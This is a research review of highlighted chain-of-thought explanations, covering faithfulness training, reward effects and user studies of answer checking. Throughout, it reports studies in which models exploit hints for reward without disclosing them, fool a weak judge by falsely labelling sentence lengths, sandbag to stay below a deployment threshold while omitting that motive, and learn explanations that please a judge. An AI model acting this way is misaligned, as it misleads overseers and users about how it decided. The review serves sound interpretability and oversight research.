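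Highlighting also requires a model to volunteer what it used. A model trained to answer a direct question about an insertion didn't mention the insertion in its explanations, so Guo's strong results may not carry over to tags. Hase and Potts's method and CREDIT both train models to disclose what they used without being asked, which makes them better starting points. But both concentrate on information that researchers added to the question, and Hase and Potts's gains shrank to about two points when the changes were more varied.

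The order of the output could matter too. In the studies by Doi's and Cheah's teams, the model explains a decision already in its context. With HoT, the model tags the question before it answers, so it would have to predict which facts it will use. Hase and Potts's models disclose hints before answering, which shows that this is possible at least for a conspicuous hint.

Suitable training data could be hard to find. Guo and colleagues point out that their method fails when a change almost never affects the model's behaviour, or almost always does, because the model can then learn to give the same explanation every time. This happened with harmful requests, which the model refused under nearly every description of the user. Much of HoT's material has the opposite problem, because its tagged facts are essential to the question and nearly every label would be "changed".

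Examples are more informative when the model sometimes uses a fact and sometimes ignores it, as Gemini did with the condition b = c = d = 0 in the maths problem. Changing such a condition would be more useful than deleting it, for training labels as well as for tests.

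## What different rewards do to explanations

The self-explanation studies reward a model for describing its own behaviour correctly. Most RL rewards something else, usually a correct final answer, and the model's explanations can change as a side effect. A developer who wants to train a model to highlight the facts behind its answers needs to know which rewards make explanations more informative and which only make them look better.

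### Rewarding correct answers

Researchers usually measure disclosure with a hint test like ReFIne's, often on multiple-choice questions. They count how often a model mentions a hint that changed its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of hint, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports its main results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. RL on correct answers improved disclosure a little, but the improvement levelled off.

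When training led the models to exploit the hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. Training rewarded the wrong answer that the hint pointed to if a question had a hint, and the correct answer otherwise. By the end, the model followed the hints more than 99% of the time but mentioned them only 11% of the time, up from 8%.

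These hints are easy to follow without any written reasoning, so a model gains nothing by writing about them. The same thing happens when a hint is only usually correct. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes an arithmetic experiment in which 75% of the training hints were correct, so a model could score about 75% by following them without doing any sums. Ordinary RL taught the model to follow wrong hints as well, while the rate at which it mentioned them stayed low and erratic. Four modified training methods all raised that rate substantially.

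Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked disclosure during RL on ordinary tasks, with no shortcut planted in the training data. They trained two small reasoning models with rewards for accuracy and format only. At intervals, another model read the trained models' reasoning and judged whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influential hints it identified multiplied by the share of hints without influence that it correctly ruled out. For example, identifying 80% and ruling out 90% gives 0.72. Reasoning that makes every hint look influential scores zero, so the thorough listing that may have helped ReFIne on its hint test wouldn't help here.

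| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Everything except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures use the best result from the first 300 steps, which counts lucky fluctuations as progress, so the contrast between early and late results is probably somewhat exaggerated. Of the types of training data, instruction-following tasks, which require a model to satisfy specific constraints in the prompt, gave the largest early gain. They also helped when Xiong and colleagues added them after other training. Training on science made one model's disclosure worse on several tests.

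Becoming more capable didn't reliably make the models more open. The researchers link the gains to more uniform responses and more attention to the prompt, and found little sign that answers depended more on the written reasoning. More attention to the prompt may help with highlights, but it doesn't ensure that a model tags the phrase that decided its answer. Training Khan and Bhuyan's search agents on correct answers likewise didn't clearly improve the agents' citations.

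### How more recent models score

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. A text hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged its influence in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one, but Young's hints were more explicit, so the higher score doesn't establish that models have become more open. The scores also depend heavily on the judging method. The table compares Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with a second method that first searches for key phrases, then passes unclear cases to three other models.

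| Hint | Claude as judge (%) | Key phrases first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer the grading system expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The key-phrase search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. The models' explanations seem to mention the professor almost every time but to acknowledge the opinion's influence only about half the time. A highlight on the professor's sentence could have the same problem, because it would show that the model had detected the opinion, but a reader might still think the model had used the other tagged facts.

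Young concludes that a model's training predicts disclosure better than its size does. Size explained only 7% of the variation in disclosure. But the study lists both the model that disclosed most and the one that disclosed least simply as trained with RL, so it can't show which kind of training helps.

By a simple keyword count, the models mentioned hints about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning and about 28.6% of the time in their final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told them to select exactly one option, which left no room for an acknowledgement. Either way, users who read only the answer would miss most of the disclosures, which is a reason to put highlights in the answer.

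In multiple-choice tests, a model can also pick the hinted option by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

### Reasoning that agrees with the answer

A model can get a reward for correct answers even when its reasoning doesn't support them. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied RL with very little data, wrong labels, or rewards that the models generated themselves. They used a judge model to check whether the reasoning before each answer supported that answer. They call this faithfulness, but "consistency" is a better name because the judge only compares two pieces of the model's text.

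When trained on eight maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps, and its score on a standard maths test had by then risen by 10.8 points. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Many of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them, which the researchers take as a sign that it was memorising answers.

Rahman and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama's base model on 43,500 maths problems before RL. One version learned from full reasoning and another from final solutions alone. The version trained on full reasoning wrote more consistent reasoning and learned more from RL, but its training examples also contained almost four times as much text. Consistency doesn't predict successful learning in every domain. Llama and Qwen differed clearly in consistency on maths, but nearly all the models were consistent in science,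 and the two families were about equally consistent on graph problems.

An explanation can also be consistent with an answer but wrong about the input. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether an image would persuade people of a message. Untrained models tended to accept any relevant object as evidence of persuasiveness. For the message "Make coffee at home", one model called an image persuasive because it contained a coffee machine, although people had rated the image unpersuasive.

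The researchers trained four small models in several ways. One method was RL with a reward for the correct label, applied only to the tokens of the answer. Another was SFT on explanations by larger models, which knew the correct label when they wrote them. They then measured three things:

- Groundedness: does the image support what the explanation claims?
- Consistency: does the label follow from the explanation?
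- Sensitivity: does the model become less confident in its label when an image editor weakens the evidence that the explanation cites?

Average groundedness was 61.5% without training, 67.6% with the answer reward and 79.3% with SFT. SFT also raised consistency by about nine points over the untrained models. But the untrained models had the highest average sensitivity. Sensitivity, a version of the necessity half of the removal test, is the only one of the three measures that checks whether the cited evidence affects the model's decision. The SFT models mostly kept their sensitivity, though it fell notably in one of the four.

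In a sample of the explanations used for SFT, 98% to 100% were consistent with the label, but only 80% to 86% were grounded in the image. The larger models wrote the explanations starting from the label, which made consistency easy, so the smaller models in effect learned from post-rationalisations. The groundedness judge was stricter than people were, so the real gap may be smaller, but a consistency score near 100% is still little indication that the explanations are grounded in the image.

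### Rewarding explanations that a judge approves of

A developer could try to improve explanations by having a judge score them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used an early, related method called prover–verifier training. As Turpin and colleagues describe it, one model writes solutions and another verifies them in an adversarial set-up meant to make explanations more legible. Legible steps help a reader check a solution, but they may not be the steps the model used to find it.

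Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA*, use a judge that sees the question, the explanation and the model's chosen answer, along with some background knowledge but not the correct answer. The judge scores how well the explanation supports the choice. One of the paper's examples has "swallow" as the right answer. The original model picked it but claimed along the way that bats lay eggs, whereas the trained model connected the swallow to hatched offspring. The full reward is:

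R = A(1 + λT) − γ(1 − A)C − β max(C − Q, 0)

A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, C is the model's confidence in its answer, and Q is the judge's score. T rises with confidence and support and falls as the gap between them grows. λ, γ and β weight the parts. The last term penalises confidence that exceeds the judge's score. With a confidence of 0.95 and a judge's score of 0.60, the penalty is 0.35β. The model can avoid it by lowering its confidence or by writing an explanation that the judge scores at 0.95.

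Gemma-2-9B seems to have taken the second route on medical exam questions. The table compares the model before training, after RL on correct answers, and after CoRA.

| Measure (%) | Before | Correct answers only | CoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 51.8 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| Judge's support score | 81.5 | 82.6 | 94.5 |
| Average gap between confidence and support | 18.3 | 16.9 | 6.0 |

The paper's calibration figures imply that the model's average confidence stayed at about 98%, so the gap closed because the judge rated the explanations more highly, even though 44% of the answers were still wrong. A simple classifier based on the explanations' wording could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.55 where chance is 0.5.

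This is the largest rise in support among the paper's nine combinations of model and dataset. On maths, Gemma's support score rose by 7 points and its accuracy by almost 5, which looks better. The medical result isn't specific to the judge used in training, because a different model gave the scores in the table. But a judge that sees only the text can't check how the model decided, and the researchers accept that a supportive explanation may not reflect this.

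Models A and B in the earlier invented example wrote the same answers and tagged the same phrases, so a judge that sees only the text would have to give them the same scores. Training on such scores can also reward misleading explanations. If a model bases a diagnosis on a professor's opinion, an explanation that mentions this will look weaker to the judge than one that lists symptoms, so the reward favours listing symptoms whether or not the model used them. Turpin and colleagues caution that penalising what a model writes in its visible reasoning can likewise make that reasoning less informative.

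### Training a model to mention the hint

Turpin and colleagues propose verbalisation fine-tuning, which trains a model before RL to say when a hint has influenced its answer. They collected cases where a hint had changed Llama's answer but Llama hadn't mentioned it. A stronger model then took the reasoning Llama had written without the hint and edited it as little as possible to end in the hinted answer and cite the hint as the reason. They trained Llama on these edited examples with SFT, using two kinds of hint, and then ran RL with the flawed reward.

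The table gives averages for the five other kinds of hint. One comparison model first learned to ignore hints, and another had no training before RL.

| Training before RL | Mentions before RL | Mentions after RL | Responses following a hint silently after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Ignoring hints | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Mentioning hints | 43% | 94% | 6% |

Before RL, learning to ignore hints worked best. The model that had learned this silently followed hints in only 2.5% of responses, compared with 6% for the model that had learned to mention them. But once the reward favoured hints, the first model relearned to follow them and almost stopped mentioning them.

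Mentions of hints rose from 43% to 94% during RL even though the reward didn't score them. The researchers think a model that already discusses hints learns to exploit them through that discussion. Rewarding an answer also reinforces the text before it, so it can strengthen good explanations if the model starts with enough of them.

The 94% is weak evidence that the model could tell which hints influenced it, because by the end of training it followed every hint, so mentioning every hint was always right. Earlier checkpoints give a fairer test because some hints still had no effect. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential hints mentioned and the share of hints without effect left out, peaked at 77% and then fell to 57%, where 50% is chance, as the model drifted towards mentioning hints every time. Its mentions also became less useful. Before RL, most of them gave the answer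 the model would have chosen without the hint, but afterwards most only noted that there was a hint.

The result extended to hints that the RL didn't reward. In a separate run with three such hints, the model followed them 72% of the time and mentioned them 74% of the time. The hints influenced 15% of responses without being mentioned, compared with 63% for the model without the extra training. However, all the hints resembled each other, and each pointed to a particular answer. An ordinary fact in a long question, such as the length of Tony's shift, is much less conspicuous.

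### Scoring honesty separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method in which the model is asked for a separate report after its main answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. The answer and the report are rewarded separately, and the report's reward depends only on its honesty, so admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

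OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess in 4.4% of responses. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model broke instructions. If it did so in 20% of responses, for example, it left 22% of its failures unconfessed.

A more informative experiment used a weak judge for both rewards. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences, whatever their real length. The judge of the confessions was just as easy to fool, but the confessions became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly all the failures.

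Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* by comparing the model's options. If an honest attempt at a task has a 10% chance of success and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, the trick earns more reward on average. In the confession, another trick might also work 50% of the time, but an honest admission can point to the miscounted sentence. If the judge accepts that evidence more than 50% of the time, honesty earns more.

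The argument is persuasive for failures that a judge can verify, but it is harder to apply to highlights. A judge can easily count the words in a sentence, for example, once they know which sentence to check. To know whether a model used "8-hour shift", the judge would need the result of a removal test or a similar experiment.

In Barak and colleagues' tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the chain of thought. They point out that these tests aren't a perfect match, because confessions are about wrongdoing. In another test, a model had a reason to underperform, because a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. After confession training, it seemed to confess less often on this test. In most of the cases they inspected, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying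 to stay below the threshold. These confessions left out the cause of the wrong answers, which an explanatory highlight is supposed to supply.

The other failures mostly happened because the model hadn't detected its own mistake. Separate scoring removes an incentive to hide something, but it can't make a model report an influence it can't detect.

### What to reward and what to keep for testing

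It is safest to reward properties of a highlight that a script can check. Rewarding correct answers is also reasonable, as long as the developer doesn't take better answers as evidence of better highlights. A judge's overall opinion of the highlights is better used to test how useful they look to a reader than as a reward. Rewarding narrower judgements, such as whether an image contains a coffee machine, is less risky because the judge can check them against the input.

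The best available reward for faithfulness measures the model's behaviour, such as whether its answer changes when the tagged condition changes. The developer should then evaluate the model with a different test that wasn't used in training. If the model was rewarded based on the effect of deleting text, the final test could change conditions and plant text instead, using kinds of question the model hasn't seen. Without a separate test, a higher score may only show that the model has learned the scoring rule. Cheah's team, for example, gave full marks to an explanation that included the right word but contradicted the answer.

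The confession experiments are also a good reason to score highlights and answers separately. Suppose a model follows the professor and tags the professor's sentence. If a single score covers both the answer and the tag, and the judge marks down answers that rely on authority, the model learns to tag a sentence the judge will accept more readily. A separate score for the tag, based on what changed the answer, rewards the model for tagging the professor's sentence even when the answer is wrong.

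This separation is difficult in HoT because a reward for the answer also reinforces the tags before it. Applying the answer's reward only to the answer's tokens, as Lee and colleagues did in one set-up, would avoid this. The model could also highlight in a second output after answering, like a confession, but this would lose any accuracy gained from tagging first. Neither method separates the two completely, since the same weights produce both the answer and the highlights.

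Explanations are often unfaithful even when they aren't rewarded. Llama mentioned only 8% of influential hints before Turpin's team trained it. Some developers may therefore feel that they have little to lose by rewarding explanations, but this argument supports rewards based on measured behaviour much better than rewards based on a judge's approval. Training a model to please a judge can make its explanations worse, because a model that used to omit the real reason may learn to give a convincing false one.

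A developer can also reward the highlights and leave the step-by-step reasoning unrewarded. If the reasoning relies on the professor's opinion but the highlights omit it, the mismatch is a warning that requires no extra runs of the model. Comparing the two wouldn't catch influences that appear in neither.

Optimising the prompt instead of the weights leaves more of what the system has learned readable. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compared the two approaches in three settings with exploitable rewards. Among systems that exploited the reward often, the trick was stated more consistently in the optimised prompts than in the RL-trained models' reasoning. In most of the prompt runs, the optimiser was explicitly told to look for tricks, but a further comparison suggests that the advantage doesn't depend on this. A developer could optimise HoT's demonstrations in the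 same way and read the changes. The new demonstrations might reveal a general habit, such as tagging every number, but they wouldn't show which fact decided a particular answer.

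## How highlights affect the people who check answers

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether HoT highlights help people check answers. People worked faster with highlights but also accepted more wrong answers.

### The HoT user study

The researchers collected 120 HoT responses from large prompted models. Half answered arithmetic word problems and half answered reading-comprehension questions, with 30 right and 30 wrong answers in each half. They then removed the tags from every response to make a plain CoT version.

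Sixty-three students took part, each randomly assigned to one of the two versions. Each student judged 10 responses as correct or incorrect, with at most two minutes per response and no scratch paper or outside help. The versions differed only in their colours, so this is a cleaner comparison than the one in the fine-tuning experiment.

| Average (standard deviation) | With highlights | Without highlights |
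|---|---|---|
| Time per response | 47.26 seconds | 62.38 seconds |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 84.48% (20.28) | 78.82% (28.26) |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 54.83% (30.13) | 72.21% (21.99) |

Students with highlights took 24% less time than students without them. They accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without highlights. They also accepted more of the right answers, but the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was smaller, at 39 points instead of 51. So the highlights seem to have made students more trusting and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

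The standard deviations are large. If they describe variation between students, and each group had about 32 students, the drop on wrong answers is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real. The gain on right answers is less than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

The scoring may also exaggerate the pattern. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded a verdict of "incorrect", reasoning that the student wasn't confident in the answer. A timeout therefore counted as a correct judgment if the answer was wrong and as a mistake if it was right. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would push the results in the direction the table shows.

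The paper doesn't say how often this happened. Suppose that it affected 10% of judgements without highlights and none with them, and that the students would otherwise have split evenly between the two verdicts. Accuracy without highlights would then have been 83.8% on right answers and 67.2% on wrong ones. The benefit of highlights on right answers would almost disappear, and the harm on wrong ones would fall from 17 points to 12.

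### When highlights help overall

Whether highlights improve checking overall depends on how often the model is right. If m is the share of right answers, highlights change overall checking accuracy by:

5.66m − 17.38(1 − m)

Here 5.66 is the gain in accuracy on right answers, in percentage points, and 17.38 is the loss on wrong ones. The two balance when m = 17.38 / 23.04, or about 0.75, so on these figures highlights raise overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as in the study's pool, highlights lower overall accuracy from 75.5% to 69.7%.

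The break-even point is very uncertain. If both differences were one standard error more favourable to highlights, it would fall to just under 50%. If both were one standard error less favourable, highlights would never help.

Using the same kind of calculation, Nguyen and colleagues estimated that highlights would raise checking accuracy by an average of 3.33 points across 17 datasets. Their models were right at least 80% of the time on most of these datasets, so the formula predicts a gain. But the estimated gain also includes the effect of HoT's more accurate answers. On puzzles about ordering seven objects, for example, Gemini-1.5-Flash was right 74.8% of the time with CoT and 79.2% with HoT, and the estimated checking accuracy rose by 1.2 points. If the model's accuracy had stayed at 74.8%, the estimated checking accuracy would have fallen slightly.

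The estimate also leaves out the paper's eight hardest tasks, on which no model reached 75% accuracy even with HoT. On the five of these with long inputs, Gemini-1.5-Pro averaged 35.9% with HoT and 33.7% with CoT. At those accuracies, the same formula gives a checking accuracy of 65.5% with highlights and 74.4% without.

The small HoT-trained models were right about a third of the time on their test tasks. At that rate, people would judge about 65% of answers correctly with highlights and 74% without. Someone who rejected every answer unread would be right 67% of the time. This comparison is only illustrative, because it applies results from large prompted models on two kinds of task to small trained models on other tasks. People may find a small model's mistakes easier to spot.

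Overall accuracy also gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. For every 100 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, highlights would lead people to reject about five fewer right answers but accept about 1.7 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as rejecting a right one, highlights do more harm than good even in this case. That may well be true in medicine or law.

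### Earlier research on highlighted text

Long before language models highlighted text, psychologists knew that highlighting could mislead readers. *Harmful Effects of Preexisting Inappropriate Highlighting on Reading Comprehension and Metacognitive Accuracy* (Gier, Kreiner and Natz-Gonzalez, 2009) replicated an earlier finding that inappropriate highlighting can impair comprehension. *Do highlights affect comprehension?* (Dodson, Freund and Kopak) found that irrelevant highlights harmed comprehension in readers with a particular cognitive style.

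Poor highlighting can also make people reject true statements. In *Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Plan Presentational Choices*, people checked statements against a plan. Unhelpful highlighting made them slower and less accurate than no highlighting did, and they made the most mistakes when the statement was true. The researchers suggest that people had learned to expect the relevant parts to be highlighted. If so, they may have assumed a statement was false when nothing highlighted supported it.

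*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest of these experiments. In the main part, 1,337 online workers classified research abstracts and product reviews, and the researchers varied the share of documents with useful highlights. Useful highlights often saved time but didn't make workers significantly more accurate than having no highlights. In a more demanding follow-up, the median decision time fell by 44% with highlights, from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds, again with no clear change in accuracy. Poor highlights could reduce accuracy.

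On product reviews, workers were least accurate when a third of the documents had useful highlights, and did better when none of the highlights were useful. Ramírez and colleagues suspect that workers who saw only useless highlights learned to ignore them. Highlights that are sometimes useful are harder to ignore, which is a concern for language models because their highlights are usually sensible.

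The researchers also tried automatic highlighters. One, a question-answering model, marked text as support even when the document contained none. A model trained to tag facts in every answer could easily learn to do the same.

These workers made their own decisions, whereas the students in the HoT study judged a model's answer that came with an argument for it. That could explain why even sensible highlights made the students worse at catching errors.

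### Explanations, passages and sources

Recent experiments suggest that arguments for an answer affect people differently from evidence for it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions and a model's answers. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people agreed with the model.

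| Shown with the answer | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers is so high because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement whether the model was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

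The sources were real and mostly accurate, which may not be true of sources in deployed tools. Most people (189 of the 308) never clicked a link to read them. When the model was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though people who click may also be more careful in general.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked details that a model had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 70% of the details were correct. People saw the full article, three passages retrieved by a search method, or an explanation written by a language model.

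People were quickest with explanations, taking 25 seconds per correct judgement, compared with 33 with passages and 46 with the full article. But they accepted 86.5% of the details when they had explanations, 71.5% with the article and 64.7% with passages. The averages imply that they accepted about 60% of the wrong details with explanations, 26% with the article and 19% with passages. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring only accuracy would have missed most of the difference in how often people accepted wrong details.

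HoT highlights point to evidence in the question, as a retrieved passage does, but they are part of an explanation that argues for the answer. In the user study, their effect was closer to that of an explanation than to that of a retrieved passage.

### Why faithful highlights would not be enough

Making highlights more faithful would not by itself solve this problem, because a model can use the right facts and still reason badly. For example, students accepted a wrong answer to a question about how much more money Arash needs for a music festival. The festival costs ¥420, Arash has ¥90, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model highlighted the right facts and worked out that the club would pay ¥84, but then subtracted only Arash's ¥90 from the total. It answered ¥330 instead of ¥246.

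Changing the cost of the festival would presumably change the model's answer, so the highlight on ¥420 would pass the necessity half of the removal test. A reader who checks that each coloured number matches the question will find no mistake, because the error is a missing subtraction, which is not highlighted.

In another case, a passage about an American football match describes fourth-quarter field goals of 46 and 19 yards, then a game-ending one of 37 yards. The model highlighted only the first two and answered that the kicker made two in that quarter, when he made three. These highlights may well have been faithful, since the model seems to have overlooked the last kick. A careful reader could have noticed that the 37-yard kick wasn't highlighted, but people use highlights partly to avoid reading the rest of the text.

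Highlighting all three kicks would have been less faithful but would have made the mistake easier to spot. So the most faithful highlight isn't always the most useful for checking an answer. Faithfulness matters more when the reader needs to know about an improper influence, such as when the model followed a professor's opinion.

### Safeguards

Nguyen and colleagues advise people to treat highlights as an aid to checking answers, not as proof. For future work, they suggest independent verification, uncertainty estimates and human review. Their user study already tested human review, so adding a reviewer isn't enough unless the reviewer checks more carefully than the students in the study did.

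Showing people how uncertain a model is can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested several ways of doing this. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the model more but did not make them better at detecting errors. Marking it on relations, a more structured display, made people less likely to click links or search the web. They seemed to rely on the uncertainty information instead of checking for themselves.

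A second model's opinion can also mislead people. Irons and colleagues told participants that the explanations came from a different AI that had checked the answer. But they had prompted that model to justify the answer, and it usually did so even when the answer was wrong. A model free to disagree would be a fairer test of independent verification.

It's also unclear whether highlights would help an AI checker. Nguyen and colleagues gave six models 500 responses to judge, half of them wrong, with and without highlight tags. Depending on the judge, highlights changed accuracy by −10.5 to +4.0 points on right answers and by −7.2 to +12.4 points on wrong ones. The average change across all six judges was −1.0 points on right answers and +0.9 on wrong ones, though the averages printed in the paper cover only four judges. Showing the responses as images with coloured highlights didn't clearly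 help either. The researchers call these results preliminary, and the models are now old, but the results give no reason to expect a benefit.

Interfaces that make people examine each step look more promising. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared four explanation formats with 125 students. The senior HoT author and another Auburn University researcher took part in the work. One format added colour-coded numbers, a summary of the problem and buttons that revealed one step at a time. Students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, name the faulty step.

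With this format, they judged 80.6% of solutions correctly and identified the faulty step 79.3% of the time, compared with 73.5% and 66.1% for plain CoT. A format that drew the reasoning as a graph did best, at 85.6% and 85.2%.

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so rejecting every solution would have scored 90%, more than students achieved with any format. The figures for naming the faulty step are better evidence, because students couldn't identify the step just by rejecting every solution. The study had no time limit and didn't test colour separately from the other features, so it doesn't contradict the HoT result. It does suggest that highlights may be less risky when people have time and a specific fault to find.

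An older experiment also supports giving readers something to do as they read. Gier, Herring and colleagues (2010) had students trace the text with a finger or mark it with their own highlighter. Both techniques removed the harm from inappropriate highlighting, though each test had only 30 students.

*VArify* (2026) describes related measures called cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people before they accept a recommendation. An interface might delay the answer or ask for the person's own judgement first. With highlights, it could show the plain response, ask for a verdict and only then add the colours. This would lose some of the time that highlights save. The paper also notes that such measures encourage reflection but don't show people where the error is.

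Highlights could also help people see reasons for doubt. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself like this, and with 83.3% when it didn't. Colouring the two populations and the claim they contradict might help more people notice the conflict.

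### Readers and trained highlights

The highlights in the HoT user study came from models prompted to write them. No published study appears to compare how well people check answers with and without highlights from a model trained to write them.

Training could make people more likely to trust wrong answers. Small prompted models often break the tag format, and any reader can see the error. Fine-tuning teaches the format more reliably than it teaches the model to be right, so a wrong answer may be as well formatted as a right one. Rewarding highlights that people find convincing would add to the problem. A model could instead learn to leave out highlights when it has no good evidence, but readers would have to notice that they were missing.
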